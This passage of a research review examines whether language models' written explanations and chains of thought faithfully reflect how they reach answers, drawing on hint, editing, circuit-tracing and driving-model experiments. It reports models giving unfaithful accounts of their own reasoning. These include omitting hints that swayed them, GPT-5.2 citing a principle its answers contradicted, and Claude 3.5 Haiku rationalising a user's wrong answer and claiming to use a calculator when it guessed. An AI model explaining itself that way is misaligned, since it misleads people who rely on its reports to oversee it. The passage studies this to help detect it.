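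The most persuasive evidence for their position comes from causal mediation analysis, which separates two routes by which a hint can affect an answer. If x is the question, c the reasoning written without the hint, and x_h and c_h the question and reasoning with it, then

direct effect = p(x_h, c) − p(x, c)

indirect effect = p(x, c_h) − p(x, c)

where p is the probability of the hinted answer. In an invented crash case, the probability of "fatal" is 0.10 with the original record and the original reasoning. Adding the note but keeping the old reasoning raises it to 0.30, a direct effect of 0.20. Keeping the original record but inserting the reasoning written under the note's influence raises it to 0.45, an indirect effect of 0.35. The text then carries much of the note's influence even though it never mentions the note.

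Zaman and Srivastava found an indirect effect in all nine combinations of three models and three sets of questions when the hint was the professor's opinion. With the metadata hint, the direct effect was generally larger. In one larger reasoning model, the text written under the metadata hint made the hinted answer less likely, which suggests that the hint influenced the answer in another way.

Linzmayer and Elhadad obtained a compatible result from 40 medical explanations in which a model had adopted a wrong answer without mentioning the misleading sentence. They cut each explanation off at various points, added the first part to the question without that sentence, and had the model finish it 30 times. When the misleading sentence was an invented finding, the wrong answer typically reached a probability of 50% about a third of the way through the text. When it was a bare assertion, this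 happened nearly three-quarters of the way through, which may partly reflect a model's usual tendency to settle on an answer late. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) suggests the opposite, because adding a cue in 100 examples sharply reduced the number of reasoning steps that affected the answer.

These experiments show that an explanation that omits the hint may still have contributed to the answer, but they don't show that it fairly summarizes the reasons. If the note led the model to stress the car's speed, and that emphasis then led to the answer "fatal", the explanation contributed to the answer but leaves out the note's influence. The omission matters because the experiment counts only cases in which adding the hint changed the answer. It may be fair to call such an explanation incomplete, but an agency that wants to know why the prediction changed would still get the wrong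 reason.

### Predicting the answer to a changed record

Researchers can also test explanations without using a hint. If an explanation reveals how a model makes decisions, it should help an observer predict the model's answer to a similar but altered input. This property is called counterfactual simulatability.

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, applied the idea to 18 models from five families, including GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3. None of the data concerned traffic accidents, but the set-up closely resembles predicting severity from crash records. The researchers took tables of patients, employees, bank customers and moral dilemmas, and used templates to turn each row into sentences. A model answered a yes-or-no question about a record, such as whether the patient had heart disease, and explained its answer. They then looked for another record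 in the same table that differed in one or two features. Five other language models predicted the first model's answer for the new record, once without its explanation and once with it.

Because an observer who is already right most of the time has little room to improve, Mayne and colleagues divide the improvement by the largest one possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

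If explanations raise an observer's accuracy from 80% to 85%, the normalised gain is 0.05 ÷ 0.20, or 25%. Over 7,000 pairs of records, every model's explanations raised accuracy, with increases of 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points and normalised gains of 11% to 37%. The normalised gain averaged 42.8% for diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, and some models' explanations gave no clear benefit on particular tables.

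The explanations left most of the observers' errors uncorrected, partly because no observer can perfectly predict a model that answers the same question differently on different runs. For Qwen3-32B, an observer who always knew the most likely answer would have reached a normalised gain of 77.8%, whereas the gain with the explanations was 35.6%.

Mayne and colleagues call an explanation highly misleading if it leads all five observers to the wrong prediction. This happened in about 15% of cases for the smallest Qwen model, 13% for the smallest Gemma, and roughly 7% for frontier models. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue straight ahead and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It let the car continue, explaining that since the numbers were equal, it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. When the men and women were exchanged, the same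 principle required the car to continue and kill the women, but GPT-5.2 made it swerve into the men.

In both versions, the model chose the outcome in which the men died, so the victims' sex may have mattered more than the principle in the explanation. A reader who saw only the first explanation would have had no reason to doubt it. Each answer came from a single run, so chance could have played a part, but Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question.

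Misleading explanations did not occur mainly when the most important factors changed. For breast cancer recurrence, the degree of malignancy had the largest effect on the models' answers, but changing it hardly affected the rate of highly misleading explanations. Changing whether the patient had received radiation therapy raised that rate by 83%. An explanation of a crash prediction might likewise describe the effect of speed accurately but mislead about the effect of street lighting, which could be the factor the agency wants to know about.

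### Do models know more about themselves than an observer does?

A plausible explanation might help an observer no matter which model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each model's explanation of its own answer with one by a model from another family that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations helped more in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points of normalised gain. Mayne and colleagues take this as evidence that models have some privileged knowledge of themselves.

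That advantage is small. For the GPT-5 models, the normalised gain was 35.9% with their own explanations and 31.7% with those from another family, so the other family's explanations provided 88% of the benefit. For the other families, the share was between 91% and 95%. Any capable model that had seen the question and agreed with the answer could apparently have provided most of what the observers learned. A positive gain therefore shows that an explanation is informative about the model's behaviour, but it is only weak evidence that the model was reporting on its own computation.

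Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage in a different test. They trained two small models, from the Qwen and Llama families, to predict how changes to a prompt would affect a model's behaviour. Each learned from the same number of examples about itself and about the other. Neither predicted its own behaviour better than the other model did. Before training, the two Qwen models they studied were poor at predicting changes in their own answers. When asked whether removing a hint would change its answer, Qwen3-8B almost always answered yes, while the much larger Qwen model almost always answered no.

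A model can also explain itself by naming a change that would reverse its decision, for example "with a seat belt, the prediction would have been a serious injury". An analyst can check this by making the change and running the model again. According to *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), larger models more often name changes that do reverse the decision. When the researchers guided the models with rationales in the prompt, the proposed changes became smaller and closer to human reasons, but they reversed the decision less often. A developer who adjusted a crash model's prompt until safety analysts liked the explanations could likewise make them less accurate.

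The observers in these experiments were mostly language models, and people may benefit less from explanations. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, asked 28 participants to predict GPT-4's answers to altered general-knowledge questions. With explanations, their accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, but their average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Accuracy rose by six percentage points when the new question contained added background facts, but fell by two when GPT-3.5 had written it. Some participants abandoned a correct prediction because of a convincing but irrelevant detail. The sample was small and the questions were not about roads, but explanations that raise confidence much more than accuracy would be a hazard in a safety agency.

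### Is changing the input a fair test?

Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that removing or masking parts of the input is an unreliable way to test a language model's explanations. The method assumes that similar inputs lead to similar answers unless the reasoning changes, and that each part of the input contributes independently to the answer. Both assumptions often fail for language models. Deleting a comma can change an answer, and so can asking for an explanation.

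Repeated runs and comparison edits can largely separate the effect of a specific change from random variation and from the model's reaction to any edit. Karvonen and colleagues investigated why Google's Gemma 3 misdescribed the output of a short piece of code whose two inputs were named "max" and "min". The error occurred in 26 of 30 runs, but in only one after they renamed the inputs "a" and "b". Random variation is very unlikely to explain such a difference. Removing all the surrounding code, a much larger edit, left the error about as common as before, so the model was not simply reacting to any change in the prompt. A crash researcher could change "dark" to "daylight" in one version of a prompt, reword a sentence about the weather in another, and run each version 30 times.

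Even when repeated, deletion can't always show whether an explanation is faithful. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that a language model may ignore the input and rely on what it learned in training. Models have still predicted a text's sentiment after researchers removed every word that expressed it. Suppose a model predicts a fatal crash and gives the car's speed as the reason, but the prediction stays the same when an analyst deletes the speed from the record. The explanation may be unfaithful, or the model may have inferred a high speed from the motorway and the crushed car, in which case the explanation was right that speed mattered.

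Replacing a value is usually better than deleting it, provided that the rest of the record still fits. If an analyst lowers the speed, for example, a deployed airbag may no longer be plausible. Herrewijnen and colleagues add that a model may refuse to answer unnatural inputs, and that text written by another language model may contain patterns the first model can exploit. Mayne and colleagues avoid such inputs by using only real records, but two features may then change at once, so a wrong prediction by the observers doesn't show which one the explanation misrepresented.

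Hint experiments are less exposed to the problem of deletion because they add information instead of removing it. A planted note, however, tests only whether a model reports one conspicuous influence that the researcher already knows about. A severity model given no such notes may still rely on an airbag code or a county name that its explanations leave out, and a high mention rate for planted notes would not reveal this. Researchers would have to vary the fields in real crash records to detect such omissions.

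## What editing the reasoning and looking inside the network show

Changing a crash record can show which facts affect a prediction, but not whether the model used the reasoning it wrote. To test that, researchers edit the chain of thought while keeping the question the same, or examine the numbers inside the network as it processes the text. The crash studies did neither, so the evidence comes from tests on exam questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic.

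### Four ways to edit a chain of thought

*Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) introduced four edits that later studies have repeated. The researchers had a model write its reasoning, altered the text, and asked for the final answer again with the altered text in place. Suppose a model predicts a death in an invented crash after writing: "The car left the road at 70 mph. It hit a tree. The driver wore no seat belt. Such impacts are usually fatal."

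| Edit | Applied to the crash | What researchers check |
|---|---|---|
| Early answering | Keep only the first sentence | Whether the model already gives its final answer |
| Adding a mistake | Write that the driver wore a belt, and let the model continue | Whether the answer changes |
| Paraphrasing | Reword the opening sentences, and let the model continue | Whether accuracy falls, a sign that the wording carried hidden information |
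| Filler | Replace the whole text with dots | Whether accuracy still improves, a sign that extra computing time is what helps |

For early answering, Lanham and colleagues cut the text after every sentence and recorded how often the answer matched the final one. Suppose that over many crashes the match is 40% with no reasoning, then 50%, 70%, 90% and 100% as the four sentences return one by one. Plotted as a curve, these figures have an average height of 70%, so

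area over the curve = 1 − 0.70 = 0.30

An area of zero means that the reasoning made no difference at any point. The same calculation works for added mistakes. For a model with 175 billion weights, the results varied enormously between sets of questions. Four of the eight sets were:

| Questions | Area, early answering | Area, added mistakes | Accuracy without reasoning | Accuracy with reasoning |
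|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra | 0.44 | 0.52 | 28% | 43% |
| Logic | 0.26 | 0.31 | 42% | 43% |
| Exams in 57 subjects | 0.12 | 0.21 | 68% | 71% |
| Easy school science | 0.02 | 0.07 | 96% | 96% |

Reasoning changed the final answer more than 60% of the time on algebra questions, but less than 10% of the time on three sets of science questions. How often it changed the answer had little to do with how much it improved accuracy. On the logic questions, for example, it changed many answers but raised accuracy by only one point.

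Dots did not improve accuracy, and rewording the reasoning barely reduced it. The benefit of reasoning in this model therefore came from the content of the text, not from extra computing time or a code hidden in the phrasing.

### What a changed or unchanged answer means

If a researcher edits the model's reasoning to say that the driver wore a seat belt and the model still predicts a death, the prediction did not depend on that sentence. The original sentence may still correctly describe why the model predicted a death. The network could have used the missing belt in the record to reach "fatal" before it generated the sentence. It could also have used the record again after the edit, since the record still shows no belt.

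If the prediction changes to "serious injury" after the edit, the sentence influenced it. But the prediction may also depend on an airbag code that the reasoning never mentions, and no edit to the existing sentences would reveal this. Lanham and colleagues write that reasoning produced after the conclusion is settled can still be faithful, and that influential reasoning can be unfaithful. They acknowledge that they had no separate way to observe the model's real reasoning.

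Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Analysing Chain of Thought Dynamics*, found both combinations in practice. They tracked a model's confidence in its final answer as it read its own reasoning step by step:

cᵢ = p(final answer | question and first i steps)

When a planted hint had changed the answer, the reasoning of two small models steadily raised the probability of the hinted answer even though it never mentioned the hint. In QwQ-32B, a larger model trained to reason at length, the reasoning sometimes correctly stated that the model had used the hint. In those cases, confidence in the hinted answer was high from the start and barely changed, so the statement made no difference to the answer.

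### Repeating the edits on newer models

Jia and Mu (2026), in *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, ran a large version of the mistake test. They took questions that a model had answered correctly in at least three steps, corrupted one step, deleted everything after it and made the model continue. The model could then ignore the mistake, notice and correct it, or follow it to a wrong answer. The table gives the share of runs in which it followed the mistake.

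| | School mathematics | Exam knowledge | Hard reasoning puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 (9 billion weights) | 3.9% | 22.3% | 40.9% |
| Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 12.4% | 62.8% | 65.5% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen (7 billion) | 5.1% | 2.7% | 16.8% |

The Llama row is the most relevant to road safety because the Tennessee severity model and the smaller SafeTraffic Copilot are both adapted from a Llama 3.1 model of this size. If these models wrote out their reasoning before predicting, a false statement in it might well affect the prediction.

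R1-Distill-Qwen, which learned from the reasoning texts of the much larger DeepSeek-R1, seemed almost immune to mistakes when Jia and Mu edited the steps it writes after its long private reasoning. By that point, the model may already have its answer. When *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) put a wrong number into the last sentence of the long reasoning itself, the same model gave that number as its answer in 46% to 71% of cases, depending on the language. The model may sometimes have copied the last number in view, so this result is weak evidence about the earlier steps. Still, it suggests that where the edit is made matters as much as which model is tested.

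The figures for the hard puzzles are probably too high. Two people checked a sample of these runs and judged that 40% of those counted as following the mistake were actually cases of ignoring it. Most of these errors occurred because the software had misread the final answer. In a random sample, people found that Gemma had followed the mistake in 24% of the puzzle runs, 15% of the exam knowledge runs and none of the school mathematics runs, so the order of the three tasks stayed the same.

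The split between ignoring a mistake and correcting it is much less reliable. Jia and Mu used a language model to sort these cases, and rewording its instructions changed the share of mistakes it classified as ignored from 4% to 89%.

Lewis-Lim and colleagues measured how often a model's answer after reasoning differed from the one it would have given immediately. They mainly used questions on which reasoning is known to help little, such as common-sense and analytical problems. Models trained on another model's reasoning changed their answer in 65% of cases, compared with 25% for ordinary chat models and 24% for models trained to reason by trial and error, though the last group's changes were more often corrections.

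*Investigating Faithfulness in Large Audio Language Models* (2025) repeated all four 2023 edits on two models that answer questions about sound. Both models depended heavily on their reasoning. Their answers drifted further from the originals as the researchers cut, corrupted or replaced more of the reasoning, but rewording it had almost no effect.

### Tracing a computation in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Editing the text cannot show what the network was computing while producing it. In 2025, researchers at Anthropic used a method called circuit tracing to examine this in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. They first identified features, which are patterns in the network's internal numbers that correspond to recognisable concepts. They then worked out which features influenced which others on one question, and drew the result as a graph from the words of the question to the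 words of the answer. Because such graphs are large, they grouped related features by hand. According to ht0324's review of the research, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they finally activated, suppressed or swapped features inside the original model and checked whether the output changed as the graph predicted.

*Ordinary LLMs Implicitly Take Reasoning Steps*, a news summary of the work, reports that the model's written steps matched the graph on an easier arithmetic problem but not on a harder one. On the harder problem, the user supplied an expected solution and asked the model to check it. The model wrote a justification for the wrong solution, while the graph showed it working backwards from the user's number. When the user supplied no number, the model described using a calculator, but according to the graph it had guessed.

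A reader's comment on *Tracing the Thoughts of a Large Language Model*, Anthropic's post about the research, compares the backwards calculation to how the model writes verse, picking the rhyming word first and then finding a line that leads to it. If an analyst typed "I think this one was fatal, please check", the model could build its reasoning the same way, citing speed and darkness because they lead to "fatal".

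These are the most direct observations of a mismatch between written and actual steps, but there are few of them. Anthropic says the method reveals part of what happens inside the model, so a graph can omit something important. Jia and Mu call circuit tracing labour-intensive and limited to individual examples. Šekrst (2026), in *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest*, writes that Claude 3.5 Haiku "routinely" produces reasoning that doesn't match its computation, but a few selected cases can't establish how often this happens.

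### Removing a reasoning step from the weights

Deleting a sentence from a model's written reasoning leaves the knowledge it expresses in the network's weights, so the model may still use it. *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* (2025) avoids this problem by altering the weights. The researchers take one step of a model's reasoning, such as "hitting a tree at 70 mph is usually fatal", and train the model further until it is unlikely to produce that step. A penalty during this training discourages other changes. They then ask the original question again without letting the model write out any reasoning. If the answer changes, the model was apparently using the information in that step.

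The main risk is that the training damages the model in general, which could change any answer. The researchers therefore checked that the model had unlearned the chosen step, that its other answers stayed largely the same, and that its score on a broad knowledge exam hardly changed. According to Šekrst, the method separates steps the model relies on from decorative ones, case by case.

However, Zaman and Srivastava explain that the test works only when the model gives the same answer with and without reasoning. It therefore leaves out every case in which writing the text changed the answer, which is where the text had the most effect. The standard is also lenient, since the whole text passes if one step is influential. A five-sentence crash explanation would count as faithful even if only one sentence influenced the answer.

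Perhaps for this reason, tests based on forgetting and editing can give conflicting results for the same model. Zaman and Srivastava applied both tests to reasoning that did not mention a hint. Google's small Gemma 3 often changed its answer when dots replaced its reasoning but seldom when it had forgotten a step. Two Llama models showed roughly the reverse pattern. An agency that ran only one of the tests could pick the wrong model.

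### Following a concept through the network

Other researchers look for a single concept in the internal numbers. Li, Damianou and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Faithful Reasoning in Language Models*, studied how a small version of Alibaba's Qwen3 decides whether a request for a music playlist is harmful. They averaged the model's internal numbers over harmful requests and over harmless ones, and subtracted:

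v = average(harmful) − average(harmless)

The resulting direction, v, represents harmfulness. The researchers measured how closely the model's internal numbers pointed in this direction at each step of the reasoning, then inserted a flawed step halfway through and measured again. The inserted step sometimes shifted the numbers for many steps afterwards, but in other cases the effect faded quickly, as if the model had discarded the step.

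The lasting shifts occurred in cases that Li and colleagues call hard, which they had defined as those where flawed reasoning changed the model's decisions, so some lasting internal change was to be expected. The experiment is more useful as a template for crash research. A researcher could compare fast and slow crashes to derive a direction for high speed in the model's internal representations, then test whether a model that writes about speed also represents it when choosing an injury class.

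Finding such a pattern is easier than showing that it affects the model's behaviour. Jia and Mu trained a program to predict from Gemma's internal numbers whether the model would ignore, correct or follow a mistake. The program was right 99.9% of the time, but only 75.0% after they corrected faulty labels in the data. When they then shifted the numbers in the direction the program had found, the model's behaviour changed in at most a quarter of the runs in which it had been following the mistake. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* reports a similar result for one reasoning model. Researchers could partly predict its final answer from its internal numbers, but could rarely change the answer by altering them.

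Swapping a model's internal numbers between runs gives firmer evidence of what causes its answers. Chen, Plaat and van Stein took features from a run in which a model reasoned in writing and put them into a run in which it answered directly. This made the correct answer to mathematics problems more probable in a model with 2.8 billion weights, but had no reliable effect in one with 70 million. *Bypassing the Rationale* (2026) found that the internal numbers for the reasoning text often affect the answer only in a narrow band of layers. Some models wrote plausible reasoning that had little effect on the answer in any layer.

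### Detecting unfaithful reasoning in single cases

These experiments describe how models behave on average or in a few chosen examples. A safety analyst usually has one explanation of one crash and needs to know whether to believe it. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested eleven ways of deciding this in *FaithCoT-Bench*. They collected more than 1,000 reasoning texts by four models on logic, algebra, biology and common misconceptions, and two experts labelled each text as faithful or unfaithful.

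A correct answer did not reliably indicate a faithful text, nor a wrong answer an unfaithful one. The experts considered 185 of the 790 texts with correct answers unfaithful and 189 of the 393 with wrong answers faithful.

The table gives some of the methods' F1 scores for finding unfaithful texts, averaged over the four subjects. The first column of figures also averages over the four models.

| Method | All four models | Llama 3.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
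|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 32 | 40 | 23 |
| Paraphrasing | 40 | 45 | 39 |
| Early answering | 41 | 51 | 46 |
| Adding mistakes | 45 | 57 | 40 |
| A language model judges each step | 55 | 67 | 39 |
| A language model judges the whole text | 62 | 74 | 47 |

Editing the reasoning reveals a lot about averages, but in single cases it is only modestly better than guessing. Adding a mistake worked best in algebra, where each line depends on the one before, and less well where the altered step could be irrelevant to the answer. Crash explanations often have such steps. For example, an explanation that lists speed, darkness, a wet road and no seat belt can lose any one of them and still support a prediction of "fatal".

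Shen and colleagues conclude from the lower F1 scores on Gemini's texts that stronger models write more deceptive explanations. But part of the drop occurs because F1 falls when positive cases are rarer. Even random guessing scores 17 points lower on Gemini's texts than on Llama's.

The success of the language-model judges is also less impressive than it looks. Nobody can observe a model's reasoning directly, so the experts labelled the texts by visible signs, most often skipped steps and one-sided explanations. A judge that reads the same text has an advantage in reproducing those labels. Both the experts and the judges would miss a false explanation if it were complete and orderly.

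In October 2026, Wang, He and colleagues tried to do better in *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* by comparing the text with internal states. They feed a question and the finished reasoning into a model and record its internal numbers at every layer. A technique called the Jacobian lens identifies the words that these numbers make the model more likely to write. The researchers use pairs of faithful and unfaithful texts about the same question to select the words that best distinguish the two, including "provided", "statement" and "assess". For a new text, they measure how strongly the internal numbers favour these words in each layer and each fifth of the text, and how this changes along the way. A logistic regression then uses these measurements to classify the text as faithful or unfaithful.

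They report balanced accuracy, the average of the shares of faithful and unfaithful texts that a method recognises, so guessing scores 0.5. Across five sets of texts, their method averaged 0.749 with Qwen3 and 0.737 with Llama 3.1. Small language models acting as judges averaged only 0.575 and 0.502 on the same texts, so the judges' good results in *FaithCoT-Bench* evidently depend on the model used and its instructions.

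Suppose an agency has 1,000 crash explanations, 300 of them unfaithful, and a detector that correctly classifies 75% of the unfaithful explanations and 75% of the faithful ones. It would correctly flag 225 unfaithful explanations, wrongly flag 175 faithful ones, and miss 75 unfaithful ones, so about 56% of its warnings would be right. The agency could use the detector to choose which explanations a person should check first, but not to certify that any particular explanation is faithful.

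A more basic problem with reading this as a comparison between a model's computation and its words is that Wang and colleagues mostly examined models that read the explanations, not the models that wrote them. The texts from *FaithCoT-Bench* came from four models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini, but the internal numbers came from Qwen3 and Llama 3.1 as they processed the finished text. These numbers may reflect signs of poor reasoning in the text, which would explain why the method works, but they don't show how Gemini reached its answer. The labels have the same origin as before, except in one set, where a text counts as faithful if it admits to using a planted hint.

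### Does severity classification need written reasoning?

A model's answer tends to depend more on its written reasoning when the model can't solve the problem without it. Lanham and colleagues showed this with addition problems, whose difficulty they could control. Reasoning changed the answer more often when there were more numbers to add, and less often in larger models. On seven of their eight sets of ordinary questions, reasoning also changed the answers of a model with 13 billion weights more often than those of a model with 175 billion. They suggest that people who need faithful reasoning may have to choose a less capable model.

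Size is probably not the cause, since *Bypassing the Rationale* found no steady trend with it. How difficult the questions are for the particular model fits the evidence better. Gemma followed planted mistakes in 7.5% of runs on high-school psychology and 53.7% on a set of obscure world facts, though the question format and kinds of mistake were the same. The kind of mistake can matter too. In hard arithmetic, Gemma followed 64.5% of wrong numbers but only 18.6% of misleading statements in words. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* offers the explanation that a model that is already confident gains little from working out the answer again, and may do better to keep its first answer than to follow a flawed argument.

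Reasoning text that contributes more to a model's answer is not always more faithful. In *FaithCoT-Bench*, experts judged 18% of the reasoning on easy logic questions unfaithful and 38% on hard ones, where models tended to skip steps or contradict themselves.

Severity classification, as researchers have set it up so far, looks like a task that models do without written reasoning. The Tennessee model and *CrashSage*'s tuned model output an injury class directly. Asking models to reason first did not clearly improve accuracy in Zhen and colleagues' study and lowered it in *CrashSage*. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' questions are the closest match to this task, and ordinary chat models mostly kept their first answer on them.

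Severity is hard to predict, and models recognise fatal crashes badly, because a crash record often leaves out facts that affected the outcome, such as the exact angle of impact. Reasoning cannot recover those facts. Writing down intermediate results helps with a long sum because the sum contains everything needed to solve it. Reasoning is more likely to be necessary for reconstructing a pile-up than for predicting severity.

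Testing whether the written reasoning affects predictions from crash records would require little more than the records and a model that runs on the agency's own computers. Researchers could ask the model for the injury class before any reasoning and again after each sentence, over repeated runs. They could then reverse one stated fact at a time, and separately replace the whole text with reasoning about a different crash. If the predictions hardly changed, the agency could stop generating the text or keep it as a commentary on the record. If the predictions followed the reasoning about the other crash, the text would be influencing them, and the agency would have to worry that a single false sentence could change an injury class.

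## What experiments on driving models show

The closest evidence from road traffic comes from vision-language-action models for driving, which take in camera images, write out reasoning and output a path for the car. A typical example of the reasoning, from NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5, is "Slow down for the red traffic light ahead since it is red." These models do not predict accidents, but several teams have edited their reasoning and measured how much the path changed.

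### How the text reaches the path planner

Alpamayo 1.5 has about ten billion weights and works in two stages. A vision-language model processes the camera images and the car's recent motion, and writes a reason for the next manoeuvre, usually in one sentence. A second network, the planner, then computes the car's path for the next 6.4 seconds. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that each layer of the planner can use the numbers that the matching layer of the first network stored for the images, the motion history and the words of the reason. The planner starts from random noise and refines it step by step into values for acceleration and curvature, which determine the path.

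The written reason is therefore only one of the planner's inputs. If the planner has learned to slow down when the images contain a red light, it can do so regardless of the text. Training is meant to link the reason to the planned path. *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), NVIDIA's paper on an earlier version, describes coding each training path as 128 tokens, so that the model learns to produce reasons and paths as one sequence. A further round of training rewards agreement between them.

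Other models connect text and path differently. In AutoVLA, the same network writes the reasoning and then generates tokens that stand for short movements of the car. ORION answers three rounds of questions about the scene, but its planner receives only a list of numbers that summarises the exchange. OmniDrive's planner doesn't use the written reasoning.

### Five edits and two yardsticks

In an early test, *More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) compared models trained with and without reasoning. Leaving out the reasoning changed planning scores only slightly, while leaving out information about the car's motion and route lowered them a lot. Learning to write reasons therefore added little to the planning, but the test doesn't show whether the path a model plans depends on the reasons it has just written.

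*Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (Manalu, Wazir and colleagues, 2026) tested whether changing a driving model's written reasoning changes the path it computes. The team, from the South Korean university KAIST, let each model write its reasoning, replaced the text with an edited version, and had the model compute the path again from the same images. They tested AutoVLA, ORION, Alpamayo-R1 and Alpamayo 1.5 on 799 scenes from the DriveLM dataset and 349 driving events recorded by NVIDIA.

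| Edit | What the researchers did |
|---|---|
| Delete | Removed the text |
| Filler | Replaced it with dots and line breaks of the same length |
| Mistake | Had a language model rewrite the decision, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right" |
| Negate | Used a fixed template to reverse it, for example from stopping for a pedestrian to driving on |
| Swap | Inserted the decision from another scene |

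To allow for the effect of wording alone, the researchers also reworded each text without changing its meaning, and subtracted the shift that this paraphrase caused:

effect of an edit = shift after the edit − shift after the paraphrase

A shift is the average distance between matching points on the new path and the original one. If reversing a decision shifted the path by 0.9 metres and rewording it shifted the path by 0.3 metres, the effect of the reversal would be the difference, 0.6 metres.

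To compare models, the researchers also blanked the cameras and measured how far the path moved. The table shows each edit's effect as a share of that shift, calculated from the published distances.

| | Delete | Filler | Swap | Mistake | Negate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 19.0% | 16.6% | 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.7% |
| AutoVLA, NVIDIA events | 25.9% | 17.1% | 4.3% | 10.1% | 1.4% |
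| ORION, DriveLM scenes | 7.4% | 8.0% | 0.9% | −0.7% | 4.4% |
| Alpamayo-R1, NVIDIA events | 6.8% | 0.8% | 2.2% | 14.9% | 3.1% |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA events | 0.2% | 3.0% | 14.5% | 19.5% | 18.3% |

Replacing the text with a row of dots affected AutoVLA and ORION more than changing its meaning did. Part of this effect may come from the unusual input, since neither model normally plans a path after a row of dots.

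Alpamayo 1.5 showed the opposite pattern. Deleting the reason moved its path hardly any further than rewording it did, while all three changes of meaning had clear effects. A correct reason apparently adds little to what the planner gets from the images, but a false one can still change the path. The strongest edit moved the path by 0.64 metres, or 19.46% of the blanking effect.

Manalu and colleagues conclude that the reasoning is only weakly coupled to the driving, but whether 19.46% is small depends on what the edit's effect is compared with. Blanking the cameras removes almost all the model's information about the road, while the edit changes one decision. Even a planner that followed its text perfectly might need to move the car only a metre to pass an obstacle on the other side. It would be better to compare the shift with the distance between the original path and the one the edited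 text requires. The measure also ignores direction, so a path could move 0.64 metres without coming any closer to the required one.

The researchers also used image-editing software to erase the object that a model had given as its reason, such as a stopped truck, and ran the model again. The new reasoning no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the text depends on the images. But the path didn't always change to match. In one example, Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan changed from nudging right because of a stopped truck to nudging left because of a vehicle entering from the right, yet its path stayed about the same. The paper gives examples of such mismatches but doesn't report how often they occurred.

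### Reasons that match the path without steering it

Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the path went in the direction stated in the models' unedited reasoning. For scenes in which the reasoning included a move to the left or right, they recorded which side the path ended on.

| | Path ended on the stated side | Share | Median gap between "left" and "right" endpoints |
|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA, DriveLM scenes | 187 of 202 | 93% | 7.06 m |
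| Alpamayo-R1 | 59 of 121 | 49% | 0.27 m |
| Alpamayo 1.5 | 71 of 155 | 46% | 0.01 m |

AutoVLA's path nearly always matched its text, but changing the text's meaning had little effect on the path. Both results are possible if the text and the path have a common cause. AutoVLA receives a driving instruction as well as images, and an instruction to turn left at a junction can lead it both to write about a left turn and to plan one. When a researcher changes "left" to "right" in the text, the instruction and the images still indicate a left turn, so the model still plans one. The text would then be a good guide to what the car will do, but not evidence of why it does it.

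ORION is a clearer case, according to *VLADriveBench* by Nguyen, Guo and colleagues at Uber (2026), who ran it and both versions of Alpamayo in a driving simulator. ORION's stated intention to speed up, slow down or hold its speed usually matched what it did, more consistently than in the Alpamayo models. The researchers then inserted a text that ORION had written before braking at every step of a drive along an empty road. This shortened the distance that ORION planned to cover in three seconds by 0.437 metres on average. The same words in random order shortened it by 0.429 metres, and a text that only repeated the word "depicts" shortened it by 0.846 metres, so the text affected the path, but evidently not through its meaning.

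Alpamayo's scores are harder to interpret, because the end of a path is a poor measure of a small manoeuvre. In *Drive the Thoughts*, Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026) describe a case in which Alpamayo 1.5's stated plan was to nudge left around a rubbish bin. The road curved to the right, so the path ended 6.58 metres to the right of the car's original heading. Within its lane, however, the car moved from 0.96 metres right of the centre to 0.54 metres left of it, which matched the stated plan. The KAIST method would count this as a contradiction. It could also miss a swerve around an obstacle if the car returned to the middle of the lane before the path ended. The endpoint works well for turns at junctions, which may account for much of AutoVLA's 7.06-metre gap.

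So the figure of 71 out of 155 probably overstates how often Alpamayo 1.5's paths don't match its stated reasons. Yu and colleagues had people compare 150 of its reasons with the paths, using video and a view from above. They first set aside 50 reasons that were wrong about the scene, unsafe or illogical. Of the other 100, 26 came with a path that did not carry out the stated manoeuvre. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Yu and colleagues included changes of speed and chose scenes for variety, and one person labelled most of the pairs. But a mismatch in about a quarter of cases is a lot for a text that is supposed to explain the path.

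A mismatch can at least serve as a warning that the path may be unsafe. Seven of the 26 mismatched paths were unsafe, compared with two of the 74 that matched. Yu and colleagues had language models look for mismatches. Given only the points of the path, Claude Opus 5.5 found 18 of the 26 and raised 15 false alarms. When also given the car's position in its lane, it found 21 and raised four false alarms.

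### False reasons in a simulator

The strongest evidence that written reasoning can change how a car drives also comes from Nguyen and colleagues. On an empty simulated road, they replaced Alpamayo 1.5's reasoning with text about a car or a pedestrian that called for braking. After 5.9 seconds, the text about a car had left the simulated vehicle 20.1 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. Text that called for acceleration lengthened the planned path, but by less. On another empty road, the model's reasoning had mentioned nonexistent obstacles, such as speed bumps and animals, and the car got stuck in all four attempts. When the researchers inserted text that called for acceleration, the car finished the route every time.

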